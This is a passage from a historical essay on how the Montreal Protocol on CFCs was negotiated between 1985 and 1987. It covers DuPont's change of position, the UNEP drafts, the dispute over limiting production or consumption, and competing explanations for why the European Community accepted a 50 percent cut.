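If the United States alone had limited CFCs in refrigerators and electronics, American manufacturers would have paid more for the gases or for substitutes, while foreign competitors continued to buy cheap CFCs. An international limit would have raised costs for foreign manufacturers too. Both CFC producers and the manufacturers that used CFCs therefore had a reason to prefer a treaty to a second round of American regulation.

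Canada had a similar pattern of use but a much smaller industry at stake. According to McDonald, by the late 1980s sprays accounted for only 9 percent of the roughly 21 kt of CFCs that Canadians used each year, while refrigeration and rigid foams accounted for about 69 percent. A spray ban abroad would cost Canada almost nothing, but a deep cut in all uses would affect the products in which it had found it hardest to justify substitutes.

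### The lawsuit and the trade bills

In 1980 the EPA proposed extending controls from sprays to other uses of CFCs. Producers and their customers responded by forming the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, with DuPont's help. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little interest in new regulation and did not pursue the proposal.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1984, arguing that the Clean Air Act obliged it to follow its proposal with rules. The settlement required the EPA to publish a proposed decision by 1 May 1987 and a final one by 1 November 1987. The agency could still decide not to regulate, but it could no longer postpone the decision. The deadline also meant that the United States might adopt national rules even if the UNEP talks failed.

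In February 1987 Senators John Chafee and Max Baucus introduced bills that would have cut American CFC production steeply and restricted imports from countries without comparable controls. European and Japanese exporters could now lose American sales if their governments stayed outside an agreement. The bills had not become law when governments met in Montreal, and they came too late to explain why American industry had accepted international limits in autumn 1986. In the spring of 1987 some members of the Reagan administration, including Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, resisted the call for deep international cuts, but the president upheld it in June.

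### The change of September 1986

DuPont had argued since the 1970s that governments should wait for better science. In 1975 it also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. As late as May 1986, at the Rome workshop, Strobach warned against adopting any specific forecast of CFC growth.

In June two DuPont specialists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to test what continued growth in CFC production would do to the ozone layer, using models and assumptions similar to those in the large scientific review published earlier that year. Almost every case produced a significant loss of ozone. They recommended holding world production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its support for international limits before announcing its own in September.

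In a statement sent with a letter of 26 September, DuPont said that current emissions posed no immediate danger but that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It now expected the main scientific questions to remain open for many years, perhaps decades, so it thought it prudent to limit worldwide emissions in the meantime. It wanted a protocol to the Vienna Convention and asked that any further American rules be consistent with it.

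DuPont supported a limit on growth, but not deep cuts. A year later, as governments were concluding the Montreal Protocol, a DuPont spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that there was no need for a treaty to impose reductions. The company eventually endorsed the Protocol's 50 percent cut. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it preferred this to stricter national rules, and its support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not favour European producers.

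### Science, regulation or profit

DuPont always cited science as the reason for its position. Glas later wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that this position had evolved with the best available scientific information. The renewed growth in CFC production partly supports his account. DuPont had defended waiting because world output was not rising, but by 1986 it was, and the company's own modelling showed why that mattered. However, the science was still uncertain, as DuPont itself emphasised, and European producers who read the same assessments did not reach the same conclusion.

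Fear of American regulation explains the timing better. While Steed and McFarland worked, EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict national rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. DuPont's behaviour after the change fits this account. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile study by the campaign group Greenpeace, the company told Congress in 1987 that there was no immediate crisis to justify "unilateral regulation".

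Others suspected that DuPont wanted to create a market for substitutes. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were no longer very profitable, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. The substitutes would be harder to make, fewer companies could make them, and producers expected to sell them at 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs. A company that sold half as many tonnes at five times the price would earn two and a half times the revenue, though its costs would also be higher. Customers would pay the higher price only if governments restricted CFCs. Many could afford it, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner.

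### What the research spending shows

Chemists already knew which substitutes looked promising. One group contained some chlorine but also hydrogen, which lets hydroxyl break down most of the gas in the lower atmosphere before it reaches the ozone layer. CFC-22, already in wide use, belonged to this group. Another group, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contained no chlorine. In findings published in 1980, DuPont concluded that several compounds were safe for the ozone layer and suitable for some uses.

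Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* puts DuPont's spending on research into CFC substitutes at about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s. The company then stopped the research, saying that nobody would buy a more expensive substitute while CFCs remained legal. Greenpeace argues that DuPont stopped because Reagan's election had removed the threat of regulation. Both explanations imply that DuPont would invest in substitutes only if it expected governments to restrict CFCs.

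DuPont revived its programme on CFC alternatives in 1986, before there was a treaty, and spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In September 1987 its spokeswoman put total spending on alternatives at $15 million. That is hard to reconcile with Falkner's figure of $70 million for the 1970s, unless the spokeswoman was counting only the revived programme or the two figures cover different kinds of work. Either way, the largest yearly sums came after Montreal. This pattern fits a company preparing for limits it expected better than one that already had a finished product and needed a treaty to sell it.

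### The suspicion in Europe

European producers feared that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and the company's public statements gave them some reason to wonder. In Rome in May 1986, another DuPont manager, Paul Halter, had said that the company's expensive efforts to develop new substitutes had not succeeded. He said that the main problem was manufacturing them and that they would probably cost three to six times as much as CFCs. Four months later, DuPont said that alternatives could be on the market in volume in about five years if governments or customers provided the incentive.

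The two statements are compatible, because Halter was describing what DuPont had achieved and the September statement described what it could achieve if there was a market. Later events also make a secret breakthrough unlikely. In September 1987 DuPont still expected to need five to seven years. In 1989 it announced that by the end of 1990 it would begin commercial production of HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12 in refrigeration. ICI was expected to follow within months, whereas a decisive DuPont lead in 1986 should have left a larger gap.

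European firms had reason to fear competition from DuPont, which had a large research budget, years of earlier work, and American customers that had already given up CFCs in most sprays. A European producer that accepted limits in 1986 would give up its largest domestic market and have to compete in developing substitutes with the company best placed to succeed. European producers therefore accepted the case for limiting world production only reluctantly, and in January 1987 they still wanted a limit that allowed some growth. According to Falkner, Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

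## From deadlock in Vienna to agreement in Montreal, 1985–87

Governments left Vienna in March 1985 without agreeing on any limits on CFCs. Thirty months later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve production and use of five CFCs. In between, the dispute largely shifted from spray cans and factory capacity to how far and how fast to cut, which gases to include, and whether to limit a country's production or its use.

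### A convention without controls

In January 1985 UNEP's working group recommended that governments consult each other informally before the Vienna conference and set aside time there to finish a protocol. UNEP's report of the session gives little sign that either side was ready to change its position. The European chemical industry's federation presented calculations by Guy Brasseur and a colleague, which suggested that a spray ban would add little to the protection provided by a capacity cap. Brasseur's results of September 1986 were more favourable to the ban.

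Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March. It obliges its parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm from changes in the ozone layer and to cooperate in research, but sets no limit on any chemical. The Community won its dispute over membership, because Article 13 lets an organisation of states join even if none of its member states does, provided it takes on all the obligations itself.

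The conference also passed a resolution to continue work on a CFC protocol. In May, UNEP's Governing Council called for a workshop on controls, to prepare for new negotiations and a draft protocol in 1987. The European Commission accepted this timetable in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644* (1985) and planned a full re-examination of the Community's CFC policy for the second half of 1986. By December 1986, 27 governments had signed the Convention itself but only seven had ratified it, and it needed 20 ratifications to enter into force.

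### The workshops in Rome and Leesburg

The first part of the workshop, in Rome from 26 to 30 May 1986, was supposed to establish how much CFC the world made, how fast demand would grow and what controls cost. Delegates could not agree on growth rates or costs. According to UNEP's report, two studies of the American experience, by the firms ICF and JACA, reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The workshop concluded that the existing studies did not provide a comprehensive basis for estimating the cost of controls.

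The Rome meeting weakened the case for a treaty that covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12. Researchers from the Rand Corporation, an American policy institute, projected that by 2075 five other chemicals (CFC-113, methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride and two halons) could account for about 40 percent of emissions, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. A forecast for 2075 is highly uncertain, but John Hoffman of the EPA pointed out that production of CFC-113 had already risen sharply for two years in a row.

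A steering committee under Britain's Fiona McConnell planned the second part. It listed controls that governments might compare, including limits on production, limits on use, multi-year limits, bans on particular products, fees on production, and combinations of these. It also proposed five tests for each control: how well it protected the ozone layer, what it cost, whether it was fair, how easily governments could change it, and how easily they could administer it. The committee reminded authors not to take a position in their papers.

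Delegates applied these tests in Leesburg, Virginia, from 8 to 12 September. The workshop gave governments more to discuss than a spray ban and a capacity cap, though it was not supposed to choose a policy. One option was to limit a country's annual use, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A year later this limit became half of the compromise in Montreal.

### The proposals of December 1986

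The new working group met in Geneva under Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat. The American proposal, in UNEP's *Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons Submitted by the US* (1986), no longer mentioned sprays. Each country would freeze its emissions at the 1986 level and then cut them by 20, 50 and finally 95 percent. The text left the dates blank and put the percentages in brackets to show that they were open to negotiation.

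At least a year before each cut, a panel of scientists would review the evidence, and the parties could then change the size or timing of the cut. The American text named four CFCs and listed the halons and three other chemicals as possible additions. It would also have banned bulk imports from countries outside the protocol and exports of CFC technology to them. The toughest limit on total use in the Toronto Group's 1985 proposal had been an optional cut of 20 percent.

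Canada wanted to begin with a safe level of emissions for the whole world. Scientists would estimate it and revise it from time to time, and governments would divide it into national limits. Three quarters of the total would follow each country's share of world economic output (gross national product, GNP) and one quarter its share of world population:

national limit = global limit × (0.75 × share of world GNP + 0.25 × share of world population)

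Under a global limit of 1,000 kt, a rich country with 25 percent of world GNP and 5 percent of the population would receive 200 kt. A poor country with 2 percent of GNP and 15 percent of the population would receive 52.5 kt. The rich country's allowance would be about 11 times as large per person. An expert from a developing country called the formula discriminatory for this reason, according to UNEP's report of the session. Canada's delegate replied that it would at first be most severe for the major producers.

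The United States also disliked the formula. In a letter that UNEP (1987) circulated before the next session, it argued that governments would struggle to agree on a global limit every few years, and that the delay would prevent the long-term cuts. It also refused to allocate what it called "Rights to Pollute". It thought that under a fixed schedule, governments and industry would know from the start what they had to do and when.

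The Community presented a discussion paper and model articles, which appear in UNEP's *Provisional Proposal by the European Community* (1987). Each country would limit its production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, perhaps to the 1986 level, and governments would review the limit later. The text contained no schedule of cuts. A developing country that made no CFCs could start to produce as much as it had used in 1986. The Community stressed that this was not necessarily its formal position.

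Even so, the text no longer included the capacity cap that the Community had defended for six years. A freeze on production at the 1986 level would have taken effect at once and lowered the Community's ceiling by roughly 100 kt.

The delegates then disagreed about whether their mandate covered halons. UNEP's Governing Council had asked for a protocol on fully halogenated CFCs, in which chlorine and fluorine have replaced all the hydrogen. About half of those who spoke thought this excluded halons. The others answered that the purpose was to protect the ozone layer from any chemical that damaged it. Lang suggested starting with CFCs and leaving governments free to add other substances later.

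The session ended with an argument about dates. The Community's representative asked to move the February session to April because the Community's ministers would not discuss the subject until late March. Other delegations replied that everyone had known the date since September 1985, and UNEP kept the session in February.

### Whether to limit production or use

Most of the proposals in Geneva limited emissions, while the Community's limited production. Nobody could measure emissions directly, because CFCs leak from millions of products. The United States therefore proposed to calculate each country's emissions from its "adjusted production":

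adjusted production = production + imports − exports − amount destroyed

Take a country that makes 100 units of CFCs, exports 30 and imports 5, and destroys none. Its adjusted production is 100 + 5 − 30 = 75 units, which is roughly what its own industries and consumers use. A cut of 20 percent would affect it differently under each rule:

| What the treaty limits | 1986 level | Limit after a 20% cut | How the country could soften the cut |
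|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | 80 | Make 80, cut exports to 10 and still use 75 at home |
| Adjusted production | 75 | 60 | Still make 100, but export 45 |
| Both | 100 and 75 | 80 and 60 | If it makes 80 and imports 5, it must export at least 25 |

A limit on production alone favours exporting countries, which can keep supplying their own customers and let foreign buyers bear the shortage. Those buyers cannot easily switch suppliers, because every producer in the treaty faces the same kind of limit. A limit on adjusted production favours importing countries, which can still choose among suppliers. It also favours producers that hope to win new customers abroad, since extra exports do not count against their country's limit.

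The Community had much to gain from a limit on production alone. In 1986 it made 372 kt of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and exported 111 kt, which left about 261 kt for its own use if imports were negligible. Under a limit that halved production to 186 kt, it could have stopped exporting and cut its own use by only 29 percent. Under a limit that halved adjusted production, its own use would have had to fall to about 130 kt. In practice it would have kept some exports, but a limit on production alone would have let it cut them to protect its own use.

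The Community's main public argument was that its approach was simpler. In April 1987 the Commission's representative argued that CFCs could not be emitted if they were not produced, and that their effect on the stratosphere did not depend on where they came from. In February the Commission had called adjusted production too complicated to apply effectively. The American letter disputed this, saying that each government would have to report only its production, bulk imports, bulk exports and the amount destroyed, and that most already had the first three figures. The letter also argued that the American formula would preserve free trade within the treaty and give a share of the responsibility to countries that used CFCs but did not produce them.

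The United States had the stronger argument about paperwork, at least for trade in bulk chemicals. The calculation becomes harder if it includes CFCs inside traded refrigerators or foam. In Geneva one delegation warned that a full system of emission limits would need many new national laws. Because Community members traded with each other, a separate limit on each member's use would also have required figures for every shipment between them.

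Neither rule dealt with the delay between making a CFC and releasing it. Canada's delegate thought the delay insignificant compared with the time CFCs spend in the atmosphere. That was true of sprays but not of rigid insulating foam. A foam industry representative had told the Rome workshop that half the gas in such foam would take an estimated 60 to 80 years to escape.

### February 1987: a freeze and perhaps a cut

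When the working group met in Vienna on 23 February, the American representative said that the world had released another quarter of a million tons of CFCs since December. He complained that the industry representatives on some delegations were concerned with short-term profit. According to UNEP's report, the Commission's representative then announced that the Community now supported an early freeze on production in countries that made CFCs and on imports in countries that did not. The Community also accepted a total ban on imports from countries outside the protocol, which its December text had only proposed to study.

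The Commission also said for the first time that "some reduction in production" might be a desirable precaution, because the first full review of the controls would take a long time. It did not name a figure, and it wanted industry to have time to adjust. It offered only a study of adjusted production. Most of the other experts who answered the question preferred a limit based on emissions or adjusted production.

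Lang put the common ground into a new draft. Each country would freeze its CFCs at the 1986 level within one to three years of the protocol's entry into force, and would later reduce them by between 10 and 50 percent. The draft offered two wordings for the reduction, which would happen either *if* two thirds of the parties confirmed it or *unless* two thirds voted against it. With 30 parties, stopping the reduction would take 11 opponents under the first wording and 20 under the second. Lang described the numbers as illustrations, but from then on governments were negotiating over the size of a cut.

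The delegates also discussed banning imports from countries outside the treaty. A ban would keep countries from staying out to profit from making cheap CFCs, but it might break the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which restricted discrimination between trading partners. The group provisionally concluded that GATT's exception for protecting human, animal or plant life or health would permit the ban. At the April session a GATT legal expert agreed, but added that GATT's members would make the final judgement if one of them complained. He also warned that a ban covering more kinds of goods was more likely to be challenged.

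### April 1987: Tolba's draft

The Community's ministers gave the Commission new guidelines in March, and the Commission presented the resulting position in Geneva on 27 April. According to UNEP's report, it had three stages. Countries would freeze CFCs at the 1986 level within two years of the protocol's entry into force. They would then automatically cut production and imports by 20 percent. After that, they would decide on any further cuts in reviews every four years. The Commission called 20 percent the strictest cut that the largest possible number of countries could accept. It also insisted that other governments treat the Community as a single unit.

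Tolba asked for far more, proposing a freeze in 1990 at 1986 levels, then a cut of 20 percentage points every two years until production reached zero in 2000. Scientific reviews in 1992 and 1996 would confirm or change the plan. Sweden and Norway welcomed the plan. Switzerland wanted a cut of 50 percent within five years. Japan wanted milder measures that many countries could accept, as well as shared access to information on substitutes. The Soviet Union was willing to start at modest levels if that would bring in the majority.

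Tolba's proposal had no chance of passing as it stood, but he also took charge of the bargaining. He met the heads of delegations privately and chaired the group on control measures. The draft he brought back recorded agreement on a freeze and a first cut of 20 percent. It gave two options for a further cut of 30 percent, which would come either within six years of entry into force if a majority of the parties approved, or within eight years unless two thirds voted against it. The two cuts totaled 50 percent, the figure governments adopted in September.

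The list of gases grew as well. Delegates generally agreed to freeze CFC-113 along with CFC-11 and CFC-12, although the Community's representative cautioned that its proposals still covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12. They also agreed to limit the combined total of the gases, with the amount of each multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential, so that a country could choose which gases to cut. With a potential of 0.8 for CFC-113, for example, cutting 10 tonnes of it would count as much as cutting 8 tonnes of CFC-11. Tolba agreed to ask UNEP's Governing Council for permission to include the halons.

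A separate group under Essam Hawas of Egypt worked on what the limits should cover, combining rival formulas from Sweden and the Community. During the freeze, each country would hold both its production and its imports at or below their 1986 levels. When the cuts began, limits would apply to both production and "consumption", the new name for adjusted production. Hawas's group reported that the idea was widely accepted, but governments still had to approve it.

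This meant that the country in the example could not protect its own users by ending its exports, because its consumption would have to fall from 75 to 60. It also could not keep making 100 units for foreign buyers, because its production would have to fall to 80.

### The last issues in Montreal

Tolba held further talks on the controls in Brussels at the end of June, and legal experts met in The Hague in July to tidy the text. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987) kept the brackets in its title because governments had not settled whether to control anything but CFCs. Delegates met in Montreal on 8 September to work through the remaining problems before the formal conference opened on the 14th.

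They included three halons but only froze them. They also made the second cut harder to stop than either version in Tolba's draft. It would go ahead unless two thirds of the parties, together accounting for two thirds of all parties' total consumption, voted against it. In return, the cut took effect later, in July 1998, about 18 months after the later of Tolba's two dates if the protocol entered into force in January 1989.

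The Soviet Union had objected to using 1986 as the baseline and wanted a year after the protocol's entry into force. Governments kept 1986 but added an exception. Article 2 of the Protocol let a country add the output of new plants to its 1986 figure if it had begun or contracted for them before 16 September 1987 and provided for them in national legislation before 1 January 1987. The plants had to be complete by the end of 1990, and the country's consumption could not rise above 0.5 kg per person. The Soviet Union was the obvious beneficiary, since its five-year plans had the force of law.

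The Community obtained part of what it wanted on joint compliance. Its members could meet their consumption limits together, so one could use more if another used less, but each still had to meet the production limits separately. Joint consumption limits removed the need to count every shipment between members. They would apply only if all the member states and the Community itself joined the Protocol, which gave the members that favoured a treaty a reason to press the reluctant ones to ratify.

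### The terms of September 1987

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Twenty-four countries signed it there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The main limits applied to both production and consumption. The dates for the two freezes assume that the Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed:

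| Substances | Limit | Twelve-month periods starting |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11, 12, 113, 114 and 115 | 1986 level | July 1989 |
| The same five CFCs | 80% of 1986 level | July 1993 |
| The same five CFCs | 50% of 1986 level, unless the parties vote otherwise | July 1998 |
| Halons 1211, 1301 and 2402 | 1986 level | January 1992 |

Production limits were slightly looser than those in the table. A country could exceed them by 10 percent of its 1986 output, or 15 percent once the limit fell to half that output, to supply developing countries or take over production from another member. The country in the example would have to cut its consumption from 75 units to 37.5 by the last stage, but could still make up to 65 units if the extra 15 were for these purposes.

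Members had to ban imports of the controlled substances from countries outside the Protocol within a year of its entry into force. Within three years they would list products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators, as a step towards banning those imports. Within five years they would decide whether they could also restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronic parts. A non-member could avoid these bans if a meeting of the parties found that it complied with the controls.

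Exports to non-parties also became less attractive, because from January 1993 a country could no longer subtract them when calculating its consumption. If 10 of the example country's 30 exported units went to non-parties, its consumption would count as 85 units instead of 75, and it would have to cut domestic use by 10 units.

A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled substances per person each year could delay the limits for ten years, provided its use stayed below that level. The April drafts had been less generous, suggesting thresholds of 0.1 or 0.2 kg and a delay of five or ten years. A country of 50 million people could use up to 15 kt a year. The allowance made it easier for poor countries to join but also meant that world consumption would fall by less than half.

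To enter into force, the Protocol needed the Vienna Convention to be in force and at least 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. The February draft had required only nine ratifications, from countries of any size. The new threshold meant that no large producer would have to cut alone, but it also meant that the largest could greatly delay the Protocol by not ratifying. The Protocol could hardly have entered into force without the Community, which used roughly a third of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12, though probably a smaller share of all the controlled substances.

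From 1990, and at least every four years after that, the parties would reassess the controls in the light of new evidence. They could vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on substances already in the Protocol, if that majority represented at least half of the parties' consumption of those substances. The decision would bind every party, including those that had voted against it.

### What each side gave up

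| Issue | United States, December 1986 | Community, December 1986 | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substances | Four CFCs, possibly halons and others | CFC-11 and CFC-12, possibly other CFCs | Five CFCs and three halons |
| What to limit | Adjusted production | Production | Both |
| First step | Freeze at 1986 level | Fixed limit, perhaps the 1986 level | Freeze at 1986 level |
| Scheduled cuts | 20%, 50%, then 95% | None | 20%, then 50% |
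| Imports from non-parties | Ban | Study of restrictions | Ban within a year |

The Community moved further, from a ceiling well above its actual output to a cut to half of that output. It also accepted limits on gases it had wanted to leave for later, and on consumption as well as production. As late as April it had told other governments that it would have extreme difficulty moving any further towards controlling consumption.

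In July 1988 the British minister Colin Moynihan denied that Britain had argued for a smaller cut than the Community proposed, and said that it had urged the Americans to replace bans on specific uses with an overall control (Hansard, 1988). The second claim fits the Community's long opposition to a treaty aimed at sprays. UNEP's reports don't show whether the first is true, because in 1987 the Commission presented a single position for all the members. If Britain did press for deeper cuts, it had changed its position since 1983, when it opposed any protocol that went further than the Community's existing rules.

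The Toronto Group's members gave up their original method, a ban on CFC sprays. The Protocol contains no such ban and lets each country decide which uses to cut. This approach was close to the Community's 1985 argument that governments should limit the total and leave the market to find the cheapest cuts. Canada also gave up its proposed national emission limits, and the United States accepted a limit on production that it had not asked for.

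The largest American concession was to give up the demand for a final cut of 95 percent. By the rule of thumb from UNEP's figures, halving world emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and keeping them there would eventually raise chlorine in the stratosphere to about 4.5 parts per billion (1 + 7 × 0.5), from about 2.5 in 1987. Under the limits agreed in Montreal, chlorine would therefore keep rising, though more slowly, unless governments used the reviews to cut further.

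## Why the Community changed its position

In January 1985 the Community rejected a 20 percent cut in all uses of CFCs, one of the Toronto Group's four options. In April 1987 it proposed a 20 percent cut, and in September it accepted 50 percent. If the Community's peak year for CFC use was 1976, its 1987 proposal required a larger reduction than the option it had rejected. The 1985 option limited use to 80 percent of the peak, so the Community would have had to use only about 21 kt a year less CFC-11 and CFC-12 than it did in 1983. The 1987 proposal would have cut its factories' production by about 74 kt from the 1986 level of 372 kt.

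Political scientists and diplomats have credited the change to scientists, national interest, chemical companies, American threats or West Germany. These accounts overlap, but each implies a different order of events, so the dates help to test them.

### The order of events

| Date | The Community's position | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | Capacity cap | DuPont supports a limit on worldwide CFC emissions |
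| December 1986 | Suggests a limit on production, perhaps at the 1986 level | The United States proposes cuts of up to 95% |
| February 1987 | Supports a freeze and accepts that some reduction may be desirable | US senators introduce bills to restrict imports |
| March 1987 | Ministers agree new guidelines | |
| April 1987 | Proposes a 20% cut | Scientists compare models at Würzburg; West Germany calls for severe restrictions |
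| September 1987 | Accepts a 50% cut | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | | The Ozone Trends Panel reports; DuPont supports a complete phase-out |
| March 1989 | Ministers agree to end CFCs by 2000 | The United States adopts the same date |

The model comparison at Würzburg came after the ministers' March decision, so it cannot explain the offer of a 20 percent cut, though it may have helped persuade governments to go from 20 to 50 percent. The strongest evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone came after the treaty.

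The ministers also tended to act when UNEP's timetable required it, giving the Commission new instructions a week before the December session and about a month before the April one. *Dynamic International Regimes* (Gehring, 1994) argues that negotiations can change a state's interests by changing the knowledge on which they partly depend. The Community's record fits a modest version of this argument, since regular sessions made reluctant governments restate their position every few months.

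Some of the Community's own members had helped to set the timetable for a protocol. At the end of the Vienna conference in 1985, the United States and its allies introduced a resolution calling for a workshop and a protocol by 1987. European industry opposed it. Denmark, the Netherlands and West Germany helped to pass it, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on Benedick's memoir of the same name.

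### A network of scientists and officials

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas gives the best-known scientific explanation. He credits an "epistemic community", a network of specialists in several countries who agree on what causes a problem and which policies would control it. He interviewed more than 35 people and used files from UNEP and the US State Department. He argues that the network's members gave information to governments and manufacturers, persuaded individual officials and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. In his view, their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, which then changed the circumstances in which other governments had to decide.

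Most of the members of Haas's network listed in UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* worked in the United States. They include Rowland, Molina and Watson, and the diplomats Richard Benedick and John Negroponte. The Europeans include Joseph Farman, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, and Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist at the Max Planck Institute in West Germany.

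Several dates support Haas. Watson and his colleagues wrote UNEP's policy paper in London in the summer of 1986, a few months before the Community gave up its capacity cap. That same summer, an analysis by two DuPont specialists changed the company's position. One of them, Mac McFarland, was an atmospheric scientist whom DuPont had hired in the early 1980s, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. The company therefore had someone on staff who could follow the research and check the models himself.

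But the network does not explain why governments that received the same assessments responded so differently. Watson had briefed all of them in October 1984, yet Britain and West Germany had each drawn their own conclusions by 1987. Benedick's view that science persuaded governments is not independent support for the theory, because he was the chief American negotiator, a member of the network as Haas defined it and one of Haas's sources.

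Grundmann makes the more basic objection that accounts by Benedick, Haas and Tolba wrongly suggest that governments acted because scientists agreed. The Ozone Trends Panel's report, which he considers perhaps the most important scientific information on long-term depletion, appeared only in 1988. Even then, the panel agreed that ozone was declining worldwide but not on what was causing the decline. Grundmann cites the political scientist Karen Litfin on this point. In her book on the ozone talks, reviewed in India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, Litfin treats the network as only part of the explanation. She argues that knowledge and political power shaped each other, and that the outcome depended on which of several competing interpretations prevailed.

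The dates support the objection. Michael McElroy, a Harvard scientist on UCLouvain's list, told a Senate hearing in October 1987 that there was no longer any reason to doubt that industrial chlorine played a large part in the Antarctic ozone loss. Governments had adopted the Protocol the month before, so proof cannot have persuaded them to sign.

Haas's theory is compatible with this, because specialists can agree that a risk justifies action before they agree on its cause. The risk in UNEP's 1986 forecasts was a 10 percent loss of ozone if CFC emissions kept growing by 3 percent a year. The forecasts made a freeze look sensible, but they did not determine whether governments should then cut CFCs by 20, 50 or 95 percent.

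### Costs and exposure

Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta explain each government's position by two things: how much environmental damage its country faces and how much it would cost to prevent. They set out the theory in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994) and returned to it eight years later. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, summarise it in four categories:

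| | Low exposure to damage | High exposure to damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of controls** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost of controls** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta call countries that demand strict rules "pushers" and those that resist them "draggers". For the ozone talks, they used skin cancer rates as evidence of how exposed each country was, and found that most countries behaved as their theory predicted.

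The theory fits the 1985 deadlock well. Most of the Toronto Group's members had already paid for their spray bans, while the Community still had to convert a large industry. The theory fits the 1987 agreement less well. It classes West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the talks.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta allow that better technology can turn a dragger into a supporter by making controls cheaper, but no recent advance had made them cheaper by March 1987. Hydrocarbons had been a cheap replacement for CFCs in sprays for years, and the new substitutes for refrigeration were not yet on sale.

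Governments could also have come to feel more exposed to ozone loss. The political scientists Sprinz and Vaahtoranta point out that West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, after Germans learned how badly their own forests were damaged. The ozone hole and the forecasts of greater losses towards the poles could have had a similar effect. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta left the polar losses out of their calculations because, they say, these became evident only after Montreal. But UNEP's committee was already forecasting larger losses at high latitudes in February 1986, so their measure may understate how exposed northern governments felt during the negotiations.

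The theory helps explain why the Community could accept the compromise, since it could halve its use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by cutting their use in aerosol sprays alone. But this was also broadly true in 1985, so it cannot explain why the Community changed its position when it did.

### The producers

If the Community's governments simply followed their chemical companies, the companies should have changed their position first. Benedick (2005) thought the companies had great influence. He told the US Senate that the Community had relied largely on "self-serving data and contentions" from ICI, Atochem, Hoechst and a few others, and that the Americans had come across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick had been an opponent of the Community in the dispute and was speaking 18 years later. His account, if accurate, helps explain why the Community resisted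 controls for so long, but not why it stopped resisting.

The order of events suggests that the companies did not cause the Community to change its position. In December 1986 the Community suggested, in a discussion text, holding production at a fixed level. A month later European producers still wanted a limit that allowed some growth. By April 1987 the Community was proposing a cut, but Atochem continued to oppose the treaty until the negotiations ended.

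DuPont's change of position removed an obstacle to international limits. Falkner writes that it "single-handedly" destroyed industry's united front against them. European ministers could no longer assume that every major producer considered a limit unnecessary, and they knew that DuPont expected to supply substitutes within about five years.

The companies that resisted controls also depended little on CFCs, so a government could restrict the chemicals without endangering the companies. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987. At Hoechst they brought in about 200 million Deutschmarks a year, or 0.5 percent of a turnover of around 40 billion.

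Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont and the European producers shared a long-term interest in regulation, because it would create a market for more profitable substitutes. This helps explain the companies' later cooperation. But in early 1987 the Europeans either did not see that interest or doubted that they could beat DuPont to the new market.

### American pressure

The American explanation fits the March decision more closely. Senators Chafee and Baucus introduced their import bills in February, and the Community's ministers agreed their new guidelines the following month. According to Haas, Chafee asked Benedick at a congressional hearing in May whether the bills had helped in the talks, and Benedick said they had. As a negotiator, Benedick had good reason to give a senator that answer, but the bills did threaten European exports.

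The bills cannot explain everything the Community did that winter, because it had dropped the capacity cap two months before the senators introduced them. In the month the bills were introduced, the Commission told the Vienna session that some reduction in production might be desirable. The bills are more likely to have helped turn that vague statement into a definite offer.

American pressure also had only a limited effect. In April the Community still refused to move further towards limits on consumption, which the United States particularly wanted, and its offer of 20 percent was far below the American goal of 95. Pressure could still explain the Community's change of position, since a threat may win only part of what its maker wants, but these facts suggest that the Community was looking for the smallest concession that would keep it in the negotiations.

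### West Germany's change of course

Denmark and the Netherlands had favoured stricter controls since 1983 but had not moved the Community very far. West Germany mattered more because it was one of the largest producers. It had backed the voluntary code of conduct in January 1984, but it helped to pass the Vienna resolution in March 1985 and was calling for severe restrictions by April 1987. A report by Steven Dickman in *Nature* on 14 May 1987 covered West Germany's progress towards eliminating CFCs by 2000 (cited in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta).

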